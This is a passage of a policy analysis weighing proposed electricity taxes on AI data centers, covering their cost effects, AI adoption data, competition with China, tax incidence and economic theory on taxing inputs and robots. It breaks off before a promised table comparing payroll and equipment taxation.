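Warren wants bigger data centers to pay more. Under Virginia's law and Salinas's bill, they pay more only because they use more electricity. Both set the same rate for a 2-megawatt site and a 900-megawatt one.

Congress could write a graduated tax instead, charging perhaps half a cent per kilowatt-hour at sites below 100 megawatts and 2 cents at larger ones. A company could then build several 90-megawatt buildings and argue that each was a separate data center, so lawmakers would need rules for when neighboring buildings count as one site.

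Wyden's approach is closer to the tax Warren seems to want, one on the companies that can best afford it. His strictest rules depend on how much a company owns or spends across all its sites, so splitting a campus into smaller buildings wouldn't help it avoid them. But his approach would be more complex than taxing electricity, which utilities can meter, because the government would have to work out a fair profit margin for computing that nobody sold.

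### The bill for one data center

At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data center running at full load would owe $8.76 million a year. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, when the research group Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 946 megawatts. At full load, it would use about 8.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year and owe about $83 million.

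These figures assume that a data center draws full power every hour of the year, which few do. At 90% of full load, the tax on the 100-megawatt center would be $7.9 million. The 946-megawatt figure for Colossus 2, however, covers only the computing equipment. If cooling and other building systems added 20%, the tax at full load would rise to about $99 million.

A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would add about 11% to the average price of power for industrial customers in the United States. They paid about 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour over the year to March 2026, based on the monthly figures in Protein Report's *Monthly U.S. industrial electricity price*. Those figures match the Energy Information Administration series in YCharts' *US Electric Utility Industrial Retail Price* (2025) where the two overlap. Some data centers pay much more for power, so the tax would add a smaller percentage to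 their price. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate in which the brokerage Bernstein used 15 cents, and the tax would add less than 7% to that.

But electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical 1,000-megawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. With costs spread over the useful life of the buildings and equipment, Epoch AI estimates a total of $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million for each megawatt of computing equipment. Servers, the computers that hold the AI chips, account for 60% of that total. Epoch's model assumes one type of Nvidia server, and actual costs vary with location, design and financing.

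By that measure, a 100-megawatt center costs about $850 million a year to own and run, assuming costs shrink in proportion to size. A tax of $8.76 million would add about 1% to that. It would raise the electricity bill by 11%, but electricity at 8.8 cents makes up only about 9% of the yearly cost.

A tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour shows what a far more ambitious tax would do, though nobody in Congress has proposed that rate. All the amounts below assume full load and leave out power for cooling.

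| | 1 cent | 1.1 cents | 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax, 100-megawatt center | $8.76 million | $9.64 million | $43.8 million |
| Yearly tax, Colossus 2 | $83 million | $91 million | $414 million |
| Compared with the average industrial power price | 11% | 13% | 57% |
| Compared with the yearly cost of an AI data center, chips included | 1.0% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The same cost breakdown allows a rough estimate of Wyden's tax. If a 100-megawatt AI center's receipts just covered its $850 million in costs, a 1% tax would come to $8.5 million, almost the same as an electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. At 3%, still a low single-digit rate, the tax would come to $25.5 million, the same as an electricity tax of 2.9 cents. Wyden's plan could therefore cost the largest AI companies considerably more than Salinas's, even though it doesn't tax their power.

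The two designs also treat ordinary data centers differently. A site that stores company records needs electricity but not the most expensive AI chips. If it cost $3 million a year per megawatt instead of $8.5 million, a 1-cent tax would add 2.9% to its costs, nearly three times the percentage for an AI center. An electricity tax therefore adds the largest percentage to costs for operators with cheap or old computers, which is odd for a tax on AI. A tax on receipts charges more where the computing is more valuable.

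### How large a burden City Journal is objecting to

When City Journal replied to Warren in May, the tax it was criticizing had no rate. Virginia hadn't yet passed its tax, and neither Salinas nor Wyden had published a plan. At the rates lawmakers have since chosen, an electricity tax would add roughly 1% to the cost of AI computing. If both Salinas's tax and Virginia's applied, the increase in Virginia would be about 2%. Customers' prices would rise by a smaller percentage even if operators passed on the whole tax, because the price of an AI service also covers engineers, sales staff and profit.

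A tax that adds little to a data center's costs can still take a large share of its profit. If the operator of the 100-megawatt center earned $85 million a year after costs of $850 million and couldn't raise its prices, a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would take about a tenth of that profit, and a 5-cent tax would take about half. The tax also matters more once a company has paid for its building and chips, because the company is then deciding only whether to keep the machines on. In Epoch's model, a 1-cent tax adds nearly 10% to yearly running costs.

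The tax would be small compared with what the industry as a whole is investing. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff put hyperscalers' spending on data centers at roughly $700 billion this year. The $1.76 billion that Salinas projects the tax would raise is about a quarter of 1% of that. Even at 5 cents, the tax would raise $8.8 billion if electricity use stayed at the level she assumes.

City Journal's objection would be stronger against the "bigger and bolder" taxes that Warren also wants Congress to consider. But an electricity tax would have to be very high to make up most of the cost of AI. To add even 10% to the yearly cost of an AI data center, Congress would need to charge about 9.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the average industrial customer pays for the electricity itself.

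## Would the tax slow the spread of AI?

A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would probably slow the spread of AI very little. It would add about 1% to the cost of AI computing, and few firms that don't use AI give cost as the reason. A tax several times higher could have a noticeable effect. Most of the evidence is indirect, because Virginia's tax, the closest thing to a real test, is only five months old.

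The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing power would make AI more expensive to use, whether the government charged data-center operators or their customers. It says higher costs would discourage firms, especially small ones, from adopting AI, and would also affect industries that already rely on it, such as drug development and fraud detection. ITIF doesn't specify a tax rate or estimate how far use would fall.

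ITIF also doubts that the country needs the money. It estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, and calculates that labor's share of national income, now about 57%, would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. This is a reply to people who want an AI tax to keep existing revenue from shrinking. But Warren wants to pay for new programs, which revenue might not cover even if it kept growing.

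### From the power bill to the customer

The tax would raise operators' costs, but not by much. If operators passed all of it on to customers, a company that spends $1,000 a month on AI would pay at most about $10 more.

The tax on a person's chatbot use would be tiny. A 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours of electricity, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the tax on a million of these messages would be $6. For a person who sent 50 a day, it would be about 11 cents a year. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use much more energy. If a programmer's agents used 1,000 times as much as that person's chatbot, they would need about as much electricity as an American home, and the tax would be about $110 a year.

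It is harder to say how much less AI people would buy. If customers cut their use by 2% for every 1% rise in price, which would be a strong reaction, a 1-cent tax would lower use by about 2%. Ostrovsky notes that the power AI data centers need has been roughly doubling every year. If use grows at the same pace, a 2% reduction would delay that growth by about 11 days. With a 5-cent tax, the same reaction would cut use by about 10% and delay growth by about eight weeks.

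These estimates of the delay hold only if the tax reduces use once and doesn't change how fast use grows afterward. If lower profits also led companies to spend less on research, the delay would keep getting longer.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American employers whether they used AI in any part of their business in the previous two weeks. In the first half of November 2025, 17.3% said they had. The share was 24.6% in the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's figures by the consultant Kent Applied.

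The bureau then changed the question because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The figure for the two weeks ending November 1 was 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. An earlier change affects comparisons over time more, because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and far fewer firms said yes.

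Firms have predicted their own use of AI well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that around the turn of the year 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. In July, just under 22% were using it. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match between expected and actual use in the first half of 2025. If Congress taxed AI, a slowdown in adoption might therefore appear first in firms' plans.

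Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Averaged over six surveys to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with between 21% and 24% in each group of firms with fewer than 50. But the rate among the smallest firms, those with one to four employees, was 23.3%, slightly higher than among those with five to nine. If price were the main obstacle for small firms, the smallest would probably have the lowest rate. AI use also varies by industry. In early May, about 40% of firms in the information sector and about 14% of retailers used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

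AI has a lot of room to spread inside firms that already use it. In the working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer areas of the business, such as marketing or IT. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. That is much higher than the Census Bureau's figure, which covers American employers of every size and counts each firm equally. But even these executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

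### Why firms don't use it

During the winter, the Census Bureau also asked firms with no plans to use AI why they had none. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers from North Carolina firms, which could choose more than one reason. About 56% of the state's businesses had no plans to use AI in the next six months, almost the same as the national figure, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The right-hand column below uses that percentage to convert the answers into shares of all businesses.

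| Reason | Firms with no plans to use AI | All North Carolina businesses |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not apply to the business | 63% | 36% |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | about 22% | 12% |
| Privacy or security concerns | about 22% | 12% |
| Cost | about 7% | 4% |
| Lack of skilled workers | about 6% | 3% |

Only about one business in 25 was avoiding AI at least partly because of cost. A 1% price increase would matter to even fewer, since a firm that finds AI far too expensive would not buy it with or without the tax.

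The answers probably understate the role of price. A roofer who says AI doesn't apply to the business may mean that nobody sells a useful tool for roofers at a price worth paying. If computing were cheaper, someone might develop one. The answers also don't show how existing customers would react to a higher bill, because the bureau put this question to firms that weren't planning to use AI. A software company that runs agents around the clock could spend $10 million a year on AI, and it might run fewer of them if its bill rose by $100,000.

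Comparisons between countries also suggest that having many data centers doesn't guarantee wide use of AI. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) reports that the United States has far more data centers than any other country but ranked 21st of 147 in a Microsoft study of the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The share was 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. The study didn't measure how much each person used AI, so a country with fewer but heavier users would rank low.

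Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly AI's abilities improve. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation, even if electricity for the computers were cheaper.

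Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Their argument counts against City Journal only indirectly, because they compare organizations with AI's abilities rather than with the supply of data centers. A company could be slow to reorganize and also unable to get enough computing power.

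Some historical evidence supports their view. ChinaTalk cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's account of the late 19th century, when Germany led in inventing chemical processes but the United States caught up by training more chemical engineers to apply them. If AI follows that pattern, its spread will depend heavily on how many accountants, nurses and managers learn to use it well.

### When power and chips are scarce

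City Journal is right that energy and data centers are in short supply. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Companies that have chips may then have to wait for a grid connection. In 2025, Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028 and warned that the country's energy system wasn't equipped to grow that fast. The industry's challenge is whether utilities can deliver dependable power where companies want to build, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

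ITIF wants regulators to fix slow grid connections. In *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), it urged the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to let grid operators recover their costs only if they speed up the studies required before a new site can connect.

Many companies have stopped waiting and plan to generate their own electricity, mostly from natural gas. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts this planned gas capacity at 177 gigawatts, enough to supply 65% of American homes. Companies may not build all of it, but the plans show how urgently they want power.

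These shortages make a small tax less harmful, because construction is limited mainly by how much power and how many chips companies can get, rather than by a slightly higher cost. Suppose ten companies want to connect data centers in a region where the grid can supply six. If a tax leads one of the first six to drop out, the seventh takes its place, and the region still gets six data centers. Similarly, as long as manufacturers can sell every chip they make, another buyer will take the chips that a company gives up, although that buyer might be in another country.

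Companies also lose far more from delay than they would from the tax. A company that has to wait a month for electricity after finishing a 100-megawatt data center and installing its chips wastes about $63 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of what a center that size costs to own. A 1-cent tax would take about seven years to cost as much. Ostrovsky also says that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably be able to pay for the power. xAI, for example, brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

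But once the shortages end and any company can get a grid connection and as many chips as it wants, cost will determine which data centers are worth building, and a tax will stop some of them. Investors in a new data center therefore have to consider what the tax will cost after that point. Virginia's law and Salinas's bill also tax the power that companies generate themselves, which is the main way to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

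Lawmakers could also design the tax to relieve the shortage. The Salinas bill would put a fifth of its revenue into loan guarantees for energy projects. Or the tax could charge much more on the hottest afternoons and less the rest of the year, which would reward data centers for partly shutting down when the grid is busiest. That must be hard to do, or operators would do it already. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that cutting data centers' yearly electricity use by just 0.25% this way would free 76 gigawatts of capacity. American AI data centers might need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade.

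### How fast AI is getting cheaper

A 1% price increase is also small compared with how quickly AI of a given ability has been getting cheaper. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index Report* tracked the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Processing a million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. At that pace, the price falls by 1% in a little more than a day.

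Those figures are two years old, and prices don't fall equally fast for every kind of task. But even if the price of a given ability only halved each year, it would fall by 1% in about five days. A small law firm that turned down a contract-review tool because the tax made it slightly too expensive could probably afford the same tool within weeks.

The price would fall without the tax too, so a taxed model would still cost slightly more at any given time than an untaxed one. Customers also keep moving to more capable models. Ostrovsky finds that efficiency improvements have reduced the money and energy needed to run a model of a given ability, but that AI's total energy use keeps growing because companies build bigger models and more people use them. A company's AI bill can therefore rise even as each task gets cheaper. The tax on a given task also falls as the task uses less electricity,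 because the tax is charged per kilowatt-hour.

### Would data centers move abroad?

ITIF's second objection is that a tax would send investment and innovation to other countries. It says AI companies are already looking abroad as state and federal policymakers resist new data centers at home. It calls Brazil and Mexico the newest hotspots and notes that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a data-center hub. ITIF believes a tax would do little to slow AI worldwide and would weaken American leadership.

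This objection partly conflicts with ITIF's first one. A firm in Denver can use AI that runs in Mexico. If an operator moves there to avoid the tax, it has no tax to pass on, so the tax needn't raise the price the Denver firm pays. The United States would lose construction work, local tax revenue and some control over important infrastructure, but those losses are different from the slower adoption that City Journal warns about.

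The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend $670 billion on data centers for AI this year. If a federal tax sent even 1% of that spending abroad, the country would lose $6.7 billion of investment, nearly four times what Salinas expects her tax to raise. American incomes would fall by less than $6.7 billion, because much of the money buys chips made in Taiwan.

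A 1-cent tax might not move even 1% of the investment. Other countries have much less room for it than ITIF's examples suggest. The United States will have 56 gigawatts of data-center capacity by the end of 2026 and Latin America will have about 2, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). If 5% of American capacity moved to Brazil and Mexico, Latin America's total would more than double. Existing buildings can't move, so a tax would mainly affect where companies build next.

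That choice depends not only on cost but also on where a company can get power soon, import enough chips and get permission to build. ITIF itself attributes the interest in foreign sites to resistance from policymakers. By late April, according to Culbreth, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to pause data-center construction. A company that can't get a permit has a much stronger reason to leave than one whose costs rise by 1%.

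### Competition with China

China, the rival that American politicians mention most, has plenty of electricity. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured the country's AI centers in 2025 and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem." Yew and Wen (2026) write in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's huge investment in power could help it narrow the gap with the United States.

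So far, China's shortage of good chips has mattered more. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI data centers, built by the technology company Huawei in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible outside the buildings, then used data on Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

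Cottier and Bye's best estimate was that Horinger had the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, plausibly between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger's four AI buildings, three of them running, could draw up to 286 megawatts, about 30% as much as Colossus 2, so the site gets much less computing from each megawatt than Colossus 2 does. Its main chip has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have about two and a half times the performance of an H100. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

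The same problem affects all of China. Somala and Bye (2026) write in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is on course to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and that American export controls make it unlikely to catch up. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* that the United States also moved in November to stop Chinese companies from smuggling Nvidia chips and from renting them in other countries.

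An American electricity tax wouldn't give China any more chips. Even if it reduced American data-center capacity by 5%, the United States would still have about 53 gigawatts, compared with just over 24 in China. These totals include data centers that don't run AI. American data centers generally have better chips, so the American lead in AI computing is probably larger than its lead in capacity. If Huawei catches up in chips, China's cheap and plentiful power will matter more, and so will anything that makes American power scarcer or more expensive.

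Computing capacity may also be the wrong thing to compare. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, not a sprint to develop one decisive system. City Journal also puts the spread of AI first. The American ranking in the Microsoft study suggests that the country's weakness is getting people to use AI, and the country ranked there without any federal tax on data-center electricity.

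### Virginia and a federal tax

A company can avoid a state tax much more easily than a federal one, because avoiding a federal tax would mean leaving the country. To avoid Virginia's tax, it can build in Ohio or Pennsylvania, keep the same customers and suppliers, and stay under the same federal laws. It can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, although services that need very fast responses work better close to their users.

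Virginia's data centers can draw 9,430 megawatts, according to USAFacts, and companies have invested too much in them to move them. A company planning a new 100-megawatt center could save up to $9.6 million a year by choosing another state, but it would give up Virginia's sales-tax exemption. Building elsewhere would make sense only if the other state had a similar exemption and could supply power about as quickly.

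Five months is too short to see whether companies are making that choice. They usually pick a site and ask for power years before a large data center opens, so most of the centers opening in Virginia this winter were under way before the legislature passed the tax. Requests for new grid connections would show a change sooner, especially if they fell in Virginia and rose in neighboring states. But even those requests may not change much, because the tax is due to end on July 1, 2028. A company that starts planning a center now might not open it until after that date, and so might never pay the tax.

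If Virginia loses projects to Ohio, the country will still have as many data centers, and firms that use AI won't notice. A federal tax would apply in both states, so companies would have less reason to move between them, but more companies would pay. So even if the Virginia tax drove away many projects, that wouldn't show that a federal tax would slow AI's spread.

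## Is it sound economics to tax what AI runs on?

Economists usually advise governments to tax what people buy and to leave alone what companies use to make it. Warren's energy tax goes against that advice because a data center's electricity is an intermediate input, something a company buys to make something else. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the tax would cause little economic waste. One of the exceptions to the advice also resembles Warren's complaint that the tax code favors machines over workers.

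### The case against taxing inputs

The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave the standard argument against taxing inputs in 1971. For example, an insurer could process a batch of claims with clerks for $10,000 or with AI for $9,950. Assuming for now that there are no other taxes, it uses AI. Then the government taxes data-center electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which adds about 1% to the cost of AI computing. If the AI company passes all of that on, the insurer would pay about $10,050 for AI, so it switches to clerks. The government collects nothing, and processing the same claims uses $50 more in labor and equipment.

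A tax on the finished product avoids this waste. If the government taxes insurance policies at 1%, the insurer owes the same amount whichever method it uses, so it keeps the cheaper one. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that a government with good enough taxes on final goods never needs to push firms toward costlier methods, even if it wants to redistribute income.

The waste grows much faster than the tax rate. Suppose 1,000 companies each spend $10,000 on AI, and hiring clerks to do the same work would cost each company between $10,000 and $12,000, with the companies spread evenly across that range. A 1% tax makes 50 companies switch to clerks. They spend an average of $50 more than AI cost before the tax, which wastes $2,500 in total, while the government collects $95,000 from the other 950. A 5% tax makes 250 companies switch, wastes $62,500 and raises $375,000. Making the tax five times as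 high therefore wastes 25 times as much. The country loses less than 3 cents for each dollar raised by the 1% tax and about 17 cents for each dollar raised by the 5% tax.

An electricity tax would also distort choices about where to do computing. Under Salinas's bill, a clinic that keeps its records on a few inefficient servers in a back room would owe nothing, while a large data center that could store them with half the electricity would owe the tax.

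The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The government can tax every final good at whatever rate it chooses.
- Companies earn no economic rent, meaning profit above what was needed to make the investment worthwhile, or the government taxes all of it away.
- Markets are competitive, and prices cover any harm that production does to other people.
- Taxes on people's incomes and spending can do the redistributing.

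None of these fully holds in the United States. The country has no value-added tax, a kind of sales tax that refunds companies the tax they paid on their inputs. Muresianu notes in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that every other developed country has one. State sales taxes exclude many services and apply to many business purchases.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) applied the argument to AI in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, published a week after Warren's op-ed. He counts a tax on data-center electricity as a form of compute tax. He expects computing power to become the main intermediate input of the modern economy, so a tax on it would raise costs for weather forecasters, drug companies and everyone else who uses it.

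He also argues that the cost compounds along the supply chain, and compares it to a 10% tariff on car parts that becomes a 30% tax on the finished car. That comparison exaggerates the effect of an electricity tax. Some car parts cross a border several times and are taxed each time, but a data center would pay the electricity tax only once. The tax would then be a smaller percentage of the price at each step, and would add much less than 1% to the price of an insurance policy.

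Albrecht also objects that nobody can define taxable compute, because phones and game consoles compute too. That is a serious problem for a tax on AI calculations, but it matters less for Warren's tax, because a utility can meter a building's electricity without knowing what the computers inside are doing. For the same reason, though, her tax would also fall on film streaming.

### Who would end up paying

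Tax incidence is the question of who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends in the payment. A data-center operator that pays an electricity tax may recover the money by charging customers more or paying suppliers less. Most of the burden usually falls on whoever has the fewest alternatives.

In the short run, the burden of the tax would probably fall on the owners of data centers and the companies that sell them chips. An operator can't move a finished building. While computing power is scarce, operators can already charge as much as customers are willing to pay, so they have little room to raise prices in response to a new tax. Once the shortages end, investors will build only if they expect a normal return after tax, and more of the burden will move to other people.

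Albrecht thinks the burden of the tax will move to workers. Suppose an investor can earn 8% a year abroad and a new American tax takes 1 percentage point of the return. The investor will build in the United States only if a project there earns at least 9% before tax. The investor still earns 8% after tax, but companies build fewer projects in the United States, so American workers have less equipment, produce less per hour and earn lower wages.

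Evidence on other taxes suggests that workers bear only part of the burden. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) cites a study of tax changes across American counties in which workers bore 35% of the burden of corporate taxes. If capital could have moved with complete freedom, workers would have borne all of it. Companies can move between counties more easily than between countries, so workers' share of a federal tax might be smaller.

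Albrecht also argues that taxing capital hurts workers more as machines get better at replacing them, but this is doubtful for workers who compete directly with the machines. If a program translates a document for $20, a translator can't charge much more than $20 for the same work. If a tax raises the program's price to $20.20, the translator can charge slightly more too. But everyone who needs a translation then pays more, including other workers, so the average wage could still buy less.

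### When taxing an input makes sense

A tax on an input can make the economy more efficient if the input causes harm that its buyer doesn't pay for. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If each metric ton does $50 of damage, the right tax on electricity from that plant is 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and power from solar panels on the same site should be untaxed. A flat tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour charges the gas-powered data center too little and the solar-powered one too much. If data centers also push grid costs onto other customers, a tax could help correct that, but only if it charges more to the operators who cause those costs.

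Albrecht points out that AI could also benefit people who don't pay for it. For example, if a company learns to train models cheaply, its competitors may learn from it. Benefits like that would justify a subsidy. But he doubts anyone could design one well, and he is wary of using such arguments to justify whatever policy someone already prefers.

Taxing an input also makes sense if it is the only practical way to tax economic rent. A company that would have built a data center for an 8% return, but earns 20%, would still have built it if a tax had taken most of the difference. In theory, a tax on profits can capture this rent, but a company may report no profit while its value soars, or move its profits to a low-tax country. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that a government that can't fully tax consumption and can't distinguish rent from an ordinary return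 should tax both more heavily than it would tax an ordinary return alone.

A shortage of grid connections strengthens this argument for an electricity tax. A site that already has a connection then earns extra profit because it has few competitors, and the tax takes some of that profit. But the tax charges every site the same rate per kilowatt-hour, including one that barely breaks even.

It can also be hard to tell whether high profits are rent. If an investor puts $100 million into each of ten start-ups, nine may fail and one may return $1.1 billion. The successful company looks like a windfall, but the investor has earned only 10% overall. If the government taxed away most of the gain from that company, the investor would lose money on the ten investments together.

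### How large a robot tax should be

Limits on redistribution are another reason to tax machines. The government can tax people according to how much they earn, but it can't easily tell which low earners lost out to a robot. If it pays all low earners more and taxes high earners more to fund the payments, some people will work less. A tax on robots makes firms keep more of the workers whom robots would otherwise replace. Those workers' pre-tax wages stay higher, so the government needs to redistribute less through the income tax.

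In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning derived a formula for the best tax rate on robots, which depends mainly on how much robots change wages at each level of the income distribution. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that they drew on a study of American employment between 1990 and 2007, which found that one extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. They put the best rate between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning said that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." The best rate might fall as robots spread, because each additional robot may then affect wages less.

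These numbers don't carry over easily to AI. The industrial robots in that study mostly replaced factory workers, whereas AI could replace lawyers and programmers, who earn well above average. If AI reduced their pay but not that of cleaners and nurses, it would narrow the gap in wages. By the same reasoning, the government might want to subsidize AI. An electricity tax would also apply equally to a data center that replaces paralegals and one that helps them work faster.

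Other models give less support to a robot tax. Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, found that the government should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheap. But adjusting the income tax would achieve most of the benefit, and taxing robots differently from other equipment would add almost nothing. Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, put the best long-run robot tax at zero because taxing robots discourages too much investment. In Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), when machines can easily replace unskilled workers, the government does better to raise the consumption tax and give the extra revenue to the people who lose their jobs.

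South Korea tried something close to a robot tax in 2018, when it cut the tax credit for large firms' automation equipment from 7% to 3%. Firms in the affected industries then installed fewer robots, according to ITIF (2026). The cut cost firms 4% of a machine's price, about four times the relative cost that a 1-cent electricity tax would add to AI computing. The Korean case therefore shows that firms respond to the price of machines, but not how they would respond to a tax that small or whether Korean workers were better off.

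### Taxing AI's inputs or its use

Korinek and Lockwood give the most detailed account of when a government should tax AI's inputs and when it should tax the use of AI. They consider two stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more work, but people still own the companies and consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn.

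| Tax | What it falls on | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, digital services or robot services tax | AI services that people buy for themselves | Favored, with businesses exempt | Misses most of what AI produces |
| Compute or robot tax | The equipment that AI and robots need | A fallback if consumption taxes fall short | Favored |

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would begin by taxing a household's chatbot subscription but not a hospital's diagnostic software. They liken a compute tax at this first stage to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Warren's energy tax would fall on computing for both households and businesses, including the business use they would exempt. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which would benefit from light taxes on computing power, although the company had no input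 into the analysis.

A tax on consumers also has practical problems. A 5% sales tax would raise $1 a month from a $20 monthly subscription but nothing from a free chatbot. A tax per token could cover free services, but to exempt business use, companies would have to know whether a freelance designer was using a chatbot for a client or for a birthday card. If most spending on AI comes from businesses, exempting them would also leave much less to tax.

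Korinek and Lockwood accept one reason to tax inputs even in the first stage. A tax on technology that replaces workers could encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead. This argument, from a paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, applies when redistribution is costly. It no longer holds once AI can do nearly everything, because almost no technology would then make human work much more valuable.

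In the second stage, a tax on consumption would collect little, because AI systems would use their income to build more data centers and power plants. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting from a growing tree, where taking more this year leaves a smaller tree next year.

In their model, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% of the AI systems' capital each year, including that year's growth, or $400 billion on $10 trillion of capital. The rate doesn't depend on how fast AI grows, but that result relies on a particular assumption about how people weigh present and future consumption. Under another assumption that they consider realistic, the best rate is about 11% when capital grows fast.

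People still own AI companies and consume most of what the economy produces, so the model's first stage is the better guide to Warren's proposal. Under the model, a compute tax is a reasonable fallback if Congress refuses to adopt a national consumption tax, which gives her some support. But Albrecht quotes Korinek as telling the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money."

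### Choosing a purpose before a tax

The Tax Policy Center complains that lawmakers began arguing about which AI tax to adopt before deciding what they wanted it to do. One tax probably can't both raise a lot of money and slow AI much, because a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI will have little left to tax. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation, which would take a high tax rate.

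Warren is clearer about this than many supporters of an AI tax, because she mainly wants to raise money. But she also argues that AI companies use public resources and that the tax code penalizes hiring, and each argument supports a different remedy. If data centers strain the grid, the government should charge more when the grid is busiest. If payroll taxes discourage hiring, it could cut them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also considers a different tax design for each of AI's harms.

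Some people want an AI tax to replace the revenue the government would lose if AI took over jobs. Korinek and Lockwood note that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) counters that labor's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 21% over a decade for the tax base to keep weakening. Its model depends on other parts of the economy growing while wages fall behind.

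The Tax Policy Center cites a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner that found AI would improve the federal budget in every scenario they examined. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from about 101% of GDP now to 175% by 2056. With AI, debt in that year would be 39 to 49 percentage points lower. The largest improvement came in a scenario where AI cost workers their jobs and the gains went to the rich. Revenue could therefore remain steady even while many families needed help.

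### Does the law penalize hiring?

Warren is partly right that the tax code makes hiring people more expensive than buying machines. Employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, and workers pay another 7.65%. Companies pay no payroll tax on machines. But they can deduct both wages and equipment from their taxable profit, so the bonus depreciation that Warren criticizes accounts for less of the gap than payroll taxes do.

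The table compares a profitable company that spends $100,000 on a worker's salary with one that spends $100,000 on computers. Both pay the 21% federal corporate tax. The last column shows the result without bonus depreciation, when the company would have to spread the deduction for computers over six tax years. It discounts later tax savings by 7% a year, because a dollar saved in five years is worth less than one saved now.

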